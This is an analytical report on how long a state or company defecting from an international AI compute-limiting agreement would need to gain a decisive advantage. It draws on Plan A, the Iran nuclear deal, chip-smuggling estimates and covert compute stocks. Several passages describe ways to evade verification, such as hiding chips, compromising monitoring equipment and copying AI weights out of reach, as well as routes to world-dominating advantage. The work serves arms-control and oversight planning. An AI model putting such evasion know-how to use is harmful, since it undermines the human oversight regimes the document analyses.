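# How long a defector from a compute-limiting agreement would need to gain a decisive advantage

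## What a compute-limiting agreement limits, and how it can be broken

Under a compute-limiting agreement, states restrict how much processing capacity (compute) goes into artificial intelligence, or what the holders of that compute may do with it. Compute comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make, so chips are easier to count and inspect than ideas. Supporters want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task, because nobody yet knows how to control it or because a race to build it could end in war.

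No compute-limiting agreement is in force. Members of one would want to know how long a defector would need to gain a lead that nobody could reverse. Analysts call this period breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control. It depends first on what the agreement leaves the defector with.

### Chips, software and capability

AI developers use chips for training, inference and experiments. Training produces a model by processing a huge body of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Inference means running the finished model, and the number of chips determines how many copies can work at once. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that researchers use to test an idea before committing to a large run. Most AI chips can do all three jobs, so a data centre that answers customers' questions this week could train a forbidden model next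 week. This is much of the reason an agreement is difficult to police.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts every AI chip's processing performance into units of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The measure fits training most directly, but Dean considers it a strong proxy for inference too.

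H100e measures a stock of chips, while the size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A run's total FLOP is the number of H100e multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they work. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a hypothetical American national project in which 27 million H100e, working for 100 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100e, a convenient rate for testing the limits that follow.

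AI capability depends on software as well as compute. Better model designs, training recipes and data yield more capability from the same compute, and these gains multiply with gains in compute. If a new method reaches a given level of skill with a tenth of the operations, a developer with a fixed stock of chips gains about as much as if the stock had grown tenfold. Models can therefore keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute. Software progress also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, more chips will mean more researchers, and each advance could speed up the next in what the field calls an intelligence explosion.

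### Three designs

The strictest design would halt the advance of AI capability outright. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the terms and a full draft text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that argues for such a halt, and they fear that automated AI research could produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years. Their suggested limits are these:

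- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The numbers are reasonably consistent. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's example, sixteen H100s running continuously would reach 10²² FLOP in under six days but would need about a year and a half to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in nine days. Epoch AI's 27 million would take half a minute, so the ban is set far below the capacity of a national project.

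Because software progress can get around limits on compute, the proposal also restricts research that advances frontier AI or would undermine inspection. Such research is harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and they think the task is made somewhat easier by the small number of people with the relevant skills, which they put in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

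People could keep using existing models. Existing chips would remain, and factories could make more as long as the authorities tracked each one. So even a halt would leave a compute overhang, a stock of chips that the rules bar from dangerous research but that a defector could redirect to it.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it would have to cover everyone else too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under a pact between the two countries without global enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the political will does not yet exist.

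A cap on chips themselves would be simpler to state. Each country could hold so many H100e, or buy so many a year, and inspectors would mainly have to count them. But a country within its quota could train whatever its chips allowed, and better software would let it do more with the same quota. The closest recent proposal, by Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought, has no national quotas. His *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* suggests banning new compute and the construction of chip factories, then letting capability rise slowly through software. He acknowledges that this plan is weak because software leaks to secret projects far more easily than hardware does. To address this, he would improve information security and favor methods that work only at large scale, which a small hidden project could not use. Even so, he is unsure which approach is safer.

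The plan that Davidson was criticising does the opposite, holding back software while compute grows. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, published the plan in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but did not sign on as an author, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips and move them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side may audit. Companies keep training and selling models there, up to a capability limit that both countries raise in step. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit, at roughly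 the level of the most gifted humans. AI systems within the limit then spend years working on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before anyone builds a stronger system.

Unusually, the plan lets companies look for new algorithms but requires them to publish what they find, and an international consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told the news site Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" (*First look*). The plan therefore restricts the use of algorithms more than their discovery, and barred methods accumulate publicly.

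Meanwhile, compute grows very fast. Forethought quotes the plan's figures of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies the world's stock by five each year, and 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040, which is annual growth of between about 25% and 100%. Davidson adds this up to a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, or about ten thousand times the original stock. The second hundredfold assumes the middle of the later range. The low end gives a factor of about 20 instead, and the high end about 300, so the stock in 2040 could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 40,000 times the original.

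Ownership of compute also spreads out. The United States' share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. A defector in 2040 would have far more chips to turn to forbidden work than one in 2030, and more parties would be able to defect.

### Hidden chips and declared chips

A party can break any of these agreements with chips the inspectors know about or with chips they don't. A covert project does the forbidden work on hidden chips. In the standard example, from Astral Codex Ten, the inspectors trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, while China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can.

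In an open breakout, the defector uses chips it has already declared. A government might expel the auditors and put every data centre on its soil to work on a banned training run. The other side would know where the chips were, but might not learn for a while what they were being used for. Davidson imagines a defector that first compromises the monitoring equipment, then starts an intelligence explosion inside a declared data centre, and keeps copying the results elsewhere in case a rival destroys the building.

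The distinction matters because estimates of breakout time differ so much between defectors that a single figure would be misleading. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that the hidden 1.5%, a small stock cut off from the declared supply, would need more than a decade to yield an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on rivals who can no longer undo it. Davidson, writing about the same plan, thinks a single project working in secret could have superintelligence within a week, but his defector has the accumulated compute of the 2030s and a library of banned methods.

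Covert and overt violations also call for different remedies. Inspections and intelligence work are meant to find hidden chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that their methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. The coalition can respond to overt violations with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and then with whatever means its members have to disrupt the work. Plan A relies on a harsher threat, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), under which each side can disable or destroy the other's data centres.

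It also matters who defects. A state that breaks the agreement controls its own territory, police and army, and can keep inspectors out by force. A company has no such control, and its government can cut the power or arrest the management. It must therefore either deceive its government or have its protection, in which case the state soon becomes the defector. But a company may have an easier way to defect. Under Plan A, an AI developer with space in a licensed data centre could secretly run an algorithm that the consortium had published and barred, without having to invent the method or smuggle chips. Davidson expects the number of companies and countries with enough compute and software for this to rise through the 2030s.

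### The debate of July 2026

The question of how fast a defector could win comes from the argument over Plan A, under which the stock of chips keeps growing. Davidson's essay argues that the extra chips help to make AI safer if the deal holds, but that if it fails, they make the intelligence explosion much faster than it would have been without a deal.

In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a reader wrote that it was unclear how fast anyone could gain a decisive advantage by defecting and asked, without advocating a freeze, whether it would make sense to argue for slower compute production as well. The reader also thought that good verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson had raised, and preferred growth in hardware to growth in software because a new learning method could arrive without warning and governments would struggle to agree on which research to forbid.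 Another commenter thought the discussion pointless, given the history of failed attempts at international coordination. Someone replied that coordination can work for a time even if it later breaks down, and that Plan A allows for this.

### Diplomacy up to the end of November 2026

The United States and China have agreed to something much more modest. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. Beijing confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before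 release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump's position is unclear. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", yet Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

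Nothing announced by the end of November would limit the size of training runs, count a country's chips or let foreign inspectors into data centres. The United States limits which chips China can buy, but it does so alone and to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those controls and extended them to chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

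## Which period to measure, and where it ends

Estimates of breakout time differ partly because they measure different periods. The AI Futures Project's figure of more than a decade covers the time until the defector has a decisive advantage. Davidson's figure of a week ends at superintelligence, before the defector has turned it into weapons or wealth. The two figures would differ even if both defectors had the same chips.

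### Where the period starts

Suppose a state diverts its first chips in January 2031, begins a forbidden training run in January 2033, withdraws openly in January 2035 and gains a decisive advantage in January 2036. Its breakout time is five years, three years or one year, depending on which event the analyst counts from.

Counting from the first diverted chip covers the whole of a covert project, but that date can be hard to establish. A state might set chips aside before it signs the agreement, when doing so breaks no rule. The start of a forbidden training run is easier to define, since an agreement can set a size limit, but a defector could first spend months on small experiments that make the run more efficient. The date of an open withdrawal is clear to everyone. By then, though, the defector may have finished most of the work, and the other parties may have had years to discover it.

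The most useful place to start measuring is probably the first forbidden act, because that is when there is first a violation to detect. If a state hid chips before signing, the period starts on the day it should have declared them.

### Where it ends

The choice of end point matters at least as much. There are four main candidates:

- AI that automates AI research. The defector no longer has to wait for human researchers, but it may not yet be stronger than its rivals in any other way.
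- Superintelligence. The defector has still to build something with it.
- A usable weapon or economic lead. Rivals may yet copy it, defend against it or retaliate.
- A lead that rivals can no longer reverse.

They would probably come in roughly this order, though a defector might get a usable weapon from AI well short of superintelligence.

### What makes an advantage decisive

The usual name for the last end point, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A state could have this ability and never use it.

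Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. According to the entry, domination may also require much more than the threat of destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from present and future attacks. A state that could destroy its rivals but would be destroyed in retaliation does not meet that requirement.

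A slightly weaker test is enough for members of a compute agreement. A defector meets it when it can impose its will on all its rivals and they can no longer undo this, even if it does not govern them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly clearly passes the test, because a country whose nuclear missiles still work can threaten to fire them if a rival pushes it too far.

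Rivals can close a temporary lead, but it can become decisive if the leader disarms them or stops their research before they catch up. This requires the lead to last longer than the leader needs to exploit it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how an actor might gain such an advantage, observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes a big enough lead in AI would let one actor disempower all its opponents. There is one good historical test of that assumption.

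### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and was the only state with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The US lead was temporary because the United States did nothing effective to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. The United States also could not impose its will during those four years. The Soviet Union installed communist governments across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

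The United States may have had a decisive advantage and chosen not to use it, but it's hard to be confident of this. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall. American bombers could perhaps have hit Soviet cities in the first year while factories at home made more bombs, leaving the Soviet Union unable to recover. But the United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived a German invasion in which it lost much of its territory and army. The destruction of a few more cities might not have made it surrender.

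Even if the US nuclear monopoly was decisive in principle, the first working bomb was not enough to give a decisive advantage. The United States would also have needed more bombs, the means to deliver them and the will to start another war. An estimate of breakout time that stops at the first very powerful AI leaves out the equivalent steps.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, and that the first state to have it might stay ahead for years or indefinitely. This is a reason to expect a longer lead from AI than from the atomic bomb, which could not help anyone design a better one. Even if rivals did not catch up, a defector with superintelligence might still have to manufacture whatever it had designed.

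### Breakout time in the Iran deal

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defines Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would need to get enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for one weapon. Before the deal, American officials put this at two to three months. They wanted to extend it to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

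The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* ends the breakout period when Iran has enough uranium gas for one bomb. Iran would still have to convert the gas to powder, make the metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile, which would take several months or longer. The Association also thought Iran was very unlikely to break out for one untested bomb. Making several would take more uranium and more time, which would give other countries a better chance of noticing.

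The negotiators reached a breakout time of one year by limiting both centrifuges and uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, to under 5% for power-station fuel and about 90% for a weapon. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all slow first-generation models, and allowed only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It also cut the stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and capped enrichment at 3.67%. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), a tighter limit could make up for a looser one, so a larger stock with fewer centrifuges might give the same breakout time.

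Matthew Sharp's *Coming Up Short* gives a deliberately crude version of the calculation. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), and Iran's permitted centrifuges could perform about 5,000 a year.

1. A bomb takes about 25 kg of 90% uranium. Making this requires roughly 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium and 1,000 SWU.
2. Iran has 300 kg already, so it must make another 700 kg from natural uranium. At 4.7 SWU per kilogram, this comes to about 3,300 SWU.
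3. The existing centrifuges provide about 417 SWU a month, enough for 89 kg. If Iran also installs 340 more centrifuges each month, it has the full 1,000 kg by the end of the seventh month.
4. Enriching this to 90% takes just under two months, for a total of about nine.
5. Iran would need some time to rearrange its centrifuges for the last stage, which brings the total closer to a year.

Critics objected that Iran could also use the roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges the deal let it keep. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* replies that Iran would need considerable time to install, balance and spin thousands of machines, and that the Obama administration had taken this delay into account. A compute overhang may involve no such delay, because the chips are already installed and running.

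The one-year figure also covered only declared facilities. American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, which the Arms Control Association calls a "sneak-out". Working only at secret sites would take much longer, according to Defense One, but inspectors would also be less likely to notice. A defector from an AI agreement could likewise break out openly or work in secret.

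The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) report how the estimates changed:

| Date | Time to produce material for one bomb | Source |
|---|---|---|
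| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2019 | about 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week | Congressional Research Service |

The time to a weapon changed much less. In 2015 American intelligence judged that the steps other than enrichment would take a year and that Iran could do them while it enriched the uranium, so a weapon would take about a year in total. In April 2022 a State Department official still put those steps at about a year, even though Iran by then needed only a week to enrich the uranium. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to build a weapon. The time to enrich the uranium had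 therefore fallen about fiftyfold, while the time to a weapon had fallen by several months at most.

A country can have a short breakout time without having decided to break out. Iran spent more than three years about a week away from having enough uranium for a bomb, and American intelligence still concluded in 2025 that it was not building a weapon. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that Iran's closeness to a bomb did not deter major attacks by Israel and later the United States, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew.

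Inspectors left after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Without knowing what Iran holds, outsiders cannot calculate its breakout time with any confidence.

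A new deal could remove uranium and centrifuges, but Iran's engineers would keep what they have learned. Sharp reruns his calculation with newer centrifuges, each about six times as productive, installed three times as fast. Under the 2015 limits, Iran would now need only four to five months. If it gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, it would need perhaps six or seven, provided that it had new machines ready to install. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that he and Swanson, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, therefore want a deal to look beyond enrichment and uranium stocks to the manufacture and stockpiling of centrifuges. Software raises the same problem for AI, because a state can hand over its chips but its researchers will remember how to use new ones well.

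### A breakout time for AI

A proposal of September 2026, written in haste ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi, would design an AI pause in the same way. The pause would stop AI development at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach danger, rather than at the point of danger itself. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out biological attacks on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus. The period therefore ends when AI gains either ability.

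Neither capability is a decisive advantage. AI that automates its own research may be well short of superintelligence, and a terrorist could use a virus to kill millions without gaining power over anyone. So a pause that kept defectors two to three years from these capabilities would probably keep them further from a decisive advantage.

The author wants to be confident that the real breakout time is at least a year, so that slow institutions can react, and admits that this minimum is somewhat arbitrary. Because forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, the upper end of the target leaves a safety margin for estimates that are too long by a factor of three. The pause would still work if an estimate of three years turned out to be one year, but it might not if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

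The author estimates that, at the current pace, AI is one to two years from fully automating its own improvement, which is already less than the target. The proposal would therefore have governments destroy the weights of some of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The gain would be limited because people can already download models that the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leaders. Governments could also allow each organisation fewer chips. The author guesses that a pause permitting GPT-6 and N chips might have the same breakout time as one permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. The estimate of one to two years is based on the industry's current pace, so a defector with a small share of the industry's compute would presumably take longer.

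### Does partial progress speed up the rest?

The proposal has a wide margin because of the claim that a developer halfway to dangerous AI can use what it has built to help with the remaining research, whereas a country with half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't enrich the other half any faster.

The claim is right about uranium, although the percentages can mislead. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of enriching it to weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association, so a country with 20% uranium has nearly finished. Most of the work comes early, and the uranium already enriched saves the country that work without making its centrifuges faster. A nuclear programme can accelerate for other reasons. Iran's programme got faster after 2018 because its engineers gained experience with better machines.

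An invented example shows how much this could matter for AI. Suppose there are five equal steps to a dangerous system and each takes half as long as the one before, so they take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, or 31 in all. If a pause stops everyone after the third step, a defector needs only 3 more months to build the dangerous system. If the 31 months were spread evenly across the steps, the last two would take more than 12. To keep defectors at least a year away, the pause would have to stop everyone after the first step, with 15 months to go. And if inspectors misjudged the permitted AI by one step, so that a pause meant to stop everyone after the third step actually stopped them after the fourth, a defector would need only 1 month.

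Progress may not accelerate, because later steps may be harder than earlier ones, and experiments may need just as many chips and weeks even if a cleverer AI plans them. If the difficulty grows as quickly as the AI's help, every step takes equally long and the Iran deal's method applies unchanged. The proposal predicts that AI will cover the last fifth of the way faster than the fifth before it, but gives no measurements to support this. Ignoring the possibility would be a mistake because acceleration would quickly reduce the time available, but the argument supports a wide margin better than it supports any particular number of years.

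### Breakout time against response time

Whether a year is long enough depends on how quickly the other parties can act. According to Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, Secretary of State John Kerry said in October 2014 that a breakout time of at least a year would give them "the opportunity to respond". Iran Watch doubted that a year would be enough for new sanctions to take hold, in which case enforcing the deal would depend on the threat of force. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* warned that officials would first have to validate any sign of cheating, which alone could take months.

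The same comparison works for AI:

- Breakout time = time to stronger AI + time to turn it into power
- Response time = detection + decision + action

Defection succeeds if breakout time is shorter than response time.

The time to turn AI into power should include only the work that remains once the stronger AI exists. Iran could have worked on a bomb design while its centrifuges ran, and a defector from a compute agreement could build drone factories while training its models. Adding the full length of both tasks would overstate breakout time.

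Breakout time and response time must also start from the same event. Suppose a covert project needs 30 months from its first diverted chip to gain a decisive advantage. The other parties need 18 months from that diversion to detect the project, 3 to decide what to do and 6 to act, so they stop it in month 27. If an analyst counts response time from the diversion but breakout time from the first forbidden training run, a year later, the project seems to succeed, because its breakout time is 18 months and the response time is 27. Counting both from the training run gives a breakout time of 18 months and a response time of 15, which correctly shows that the project fails.

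Action is complete only when it has stopped the defector. Bombing half of its data centres might only slow it down. If the defector has meanwhile copied its AI to places nobody else can find, the others may lose their last chance to stop it, even if it has not yet built any weapons.

The phrase "window of defection" can mean either the time a defector needs to win or the time it has before somebody stops it. The other parties want the first to be long and the second to be short. Better inspections would shorten the time before a defector is stopped, but might not affect the time it needs to win. Taking chips away from a defector would lengthen the time it needs to win, even if inspectors took just as long to notice the violation.

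## What a defector would start with

A defector needs chips, electricity to run them, a model to build on, methods for improving it, and staff. It can copy models and methods if it gets access to them, but chips have to be manufactured, so they set the clearest limit. Most published estimates are about chips.

### Hidden chips

The AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A estimates how many chips a covert project could hold. The figures below come from online posts about the plan, in which readers quoted the supplement and the authors replied.

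In the estimate, China begins diverting chips a year before a deal takes effect. If China does this competently and the United States enforces the plan competently, the project estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100e. One author added that this figure does not account for the chance of detection.

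In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has a smaller stock of about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has one chip for every 400 in the world, or one for every 200 used for AI research and development.

Comparing the percentages with the counts requires the size of the world's stock when the deal begins. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Reaching 200 million three years later means roughly doubling every year, and one more doubling gives about 400 million in early 2030, when the scenario's pause takes full effect. With a stock of that size, the interval runs from 400,000 to 5.6 million H100e, and the median of 1.5 million is about 0.4% of the stock. The scenario's figure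 of 500,000 is near the bottom of this range, so its covert project is weaker than the median estimate.

The claim that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips is harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could find the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But Alexander applies the remaining 1.5% both to the world's chips and to China's. China has 8% of the world's compute before the deal, or about 32 million H100e in early 2030. It would therefore hide about 480,000 H100e if the 1.5% refers to its own chips, which is close to the number in the scenario, or 6 million if it refers to the world's, which is slightly more than the top of the project's range.

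A comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the modellers, puts a covert project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading AI companies had before the deal, even if the state prepared its diversion competently. If the comparison is with a single company, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e implies that the company had about 15 million, and a hidden stock of 1.5 million implies about 45 million.

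All of these estimates assume that China is the defector. The scenario assumes from the start that the United States makes only good choices, so there was less reason to work out what an American covert project could hide. The United States has ten times as many chips as China before the deal. If it hid the same fraction of its stock, 1.5%, it would have almost 5 million H100e.

### The smuggling record

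Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how well governments track chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, a third of China's, and roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had.

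Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first listed a dozen cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, taken from indictments and news reports, which total about 280,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

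The analysts reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. They think investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a median of 25%. If investigators had detected 100,000 H100e, the total smuggled would be a million at a 10% detection rate but only 125,000 at 80%. The analysts had little direct evidence for any particular rate, so they drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

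The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. The analysts multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. They assumed that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and that, for most of the period, each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the export rules. They also added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

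The two estimates roughly agree, as they should, since every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

Other estimates are not fully independent either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI modelled its second route on this work. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newest and fastest chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security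 Priority* (2025) gives several reasons to expect large-scale smuggling: American chips perform better than those China can buy legally, are more plentiful and have better software.

Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, that would buy fewer than 1,000 H100e, a tiny part of even the lowest estimate.

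Smuggled chips would be harder for a government to use than chips it had hidden itself, because many belong to private firms and would have to be gathered before they could be used in one project. Inspectors under a deal would also have powers that American customs officers lack, including joint control over the factories. Still, smugglers moved about 3% of the world's compute, which is twice the top of the AI Futures Project's estimated range. Even without the 300,000 H100e for which there is public evidence, the other 360,000 come to 1.6%. The AI Futures Project's range is plausible only if governments enforce a deal much better than the United States enforced its export controls in 2024 and 2025.

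Inspectors would also struggle to work out how many chips a country has hidden. They would subtract the chips it declares from an estimate of its total stock, but nobody is sure how large China's stock is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question as unanswered and tries two methods, counting chips by every route into the country and working backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models. If inspectors knew China's stock in early 2030 to within 10%, they could still be off by 3.2 million H100e in either direction, more than twice the median estimate of what China might hide.

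### Declared chips and reserves

A state that breaks out openly starts with far more compute than a hidden stock would provide. At the beginning of Plan A, China's 8% share would be about 32 million H100e, roughly twenty times the median hidden stock. The US's 80% share would be about 320 million.

Plan A's growth rates would multiply the world's compute by about 10,000 over the decade, from 400 million H100e to 4 trillion by 2040. China would hold 20% of that (800 billion), the United States 35% (1.4 trillion), and other countries the remaining 1.8 trillion. A covert project that still had its original 1.5 million H100e would have less than a millionth of the 4 trillion. The world total could range from 1 trillion to 16 trillion, depending on which of the plan's growth rates is used for the later years.

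A defector might not be able to use all the chips it owns. Forethought explains that under Plan A, the United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. A defector could lose most of its declared compute unless it defended its data centres abroad and found a way to run the chips without those messages. A government would have much easier access to its data centres under an agreement that left them at home.

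Each country also keeps some compute in "cold storage", a reserve that mutually assured compute destruction does not threaten. Davidson assigns 80% of the reserves to the United States, 8% to China and 12% to everyone else, the same proportions as before the deal. He does not give the total size of the reserves.

The reserves would greatly widen the American lead in compute if the two sides destroyed each other's data centres. In 2040, the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China before the destruction and ten times as much afterwards. So an American defector would keep a large lead in chips even if China carried out its threat, while a Chinese defector would end up much further behind.

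### Power

The power a covert project would need depends heavily on the age of its chips. The American national project that Epoch AI described in July 2025 would run 27 million H100e on 7.4 gigawatts (GW), or about 270 watts each. At that rate, a covert project would need 0.14 GW for 500,000 H100e and 0.4 GW for 1.5 million. The larger figure is about 7% of New York City's average use of 5.7 GW. But Epoch AI assumed that chips would become more efficient and would work at only 40% of their capacity. With the original H100 servers at full load, the two projects would need about 0.7 GW and 2.1 GW.

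Declared data centres already have a power supply, so a state that breaks out openly can start at once if it controls that supply. The 4 trillion H100e in Plan A's stock for 2040 would use several times as much electricity as the whole world generates today, even if chip efficiency improved by 40% a year until then, as Epoch AI assumed up to 2027. Plan A predicts that AI will make the economy grow fast enough to support this. Without that growth, a defector in 2040 would have far fewer chips to seize.

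### What a state can take and a company cannot

A company can defect only with the chips it owns or rents, while a state can also take its companies' chips and combine them. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that combining American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even without new power stations.

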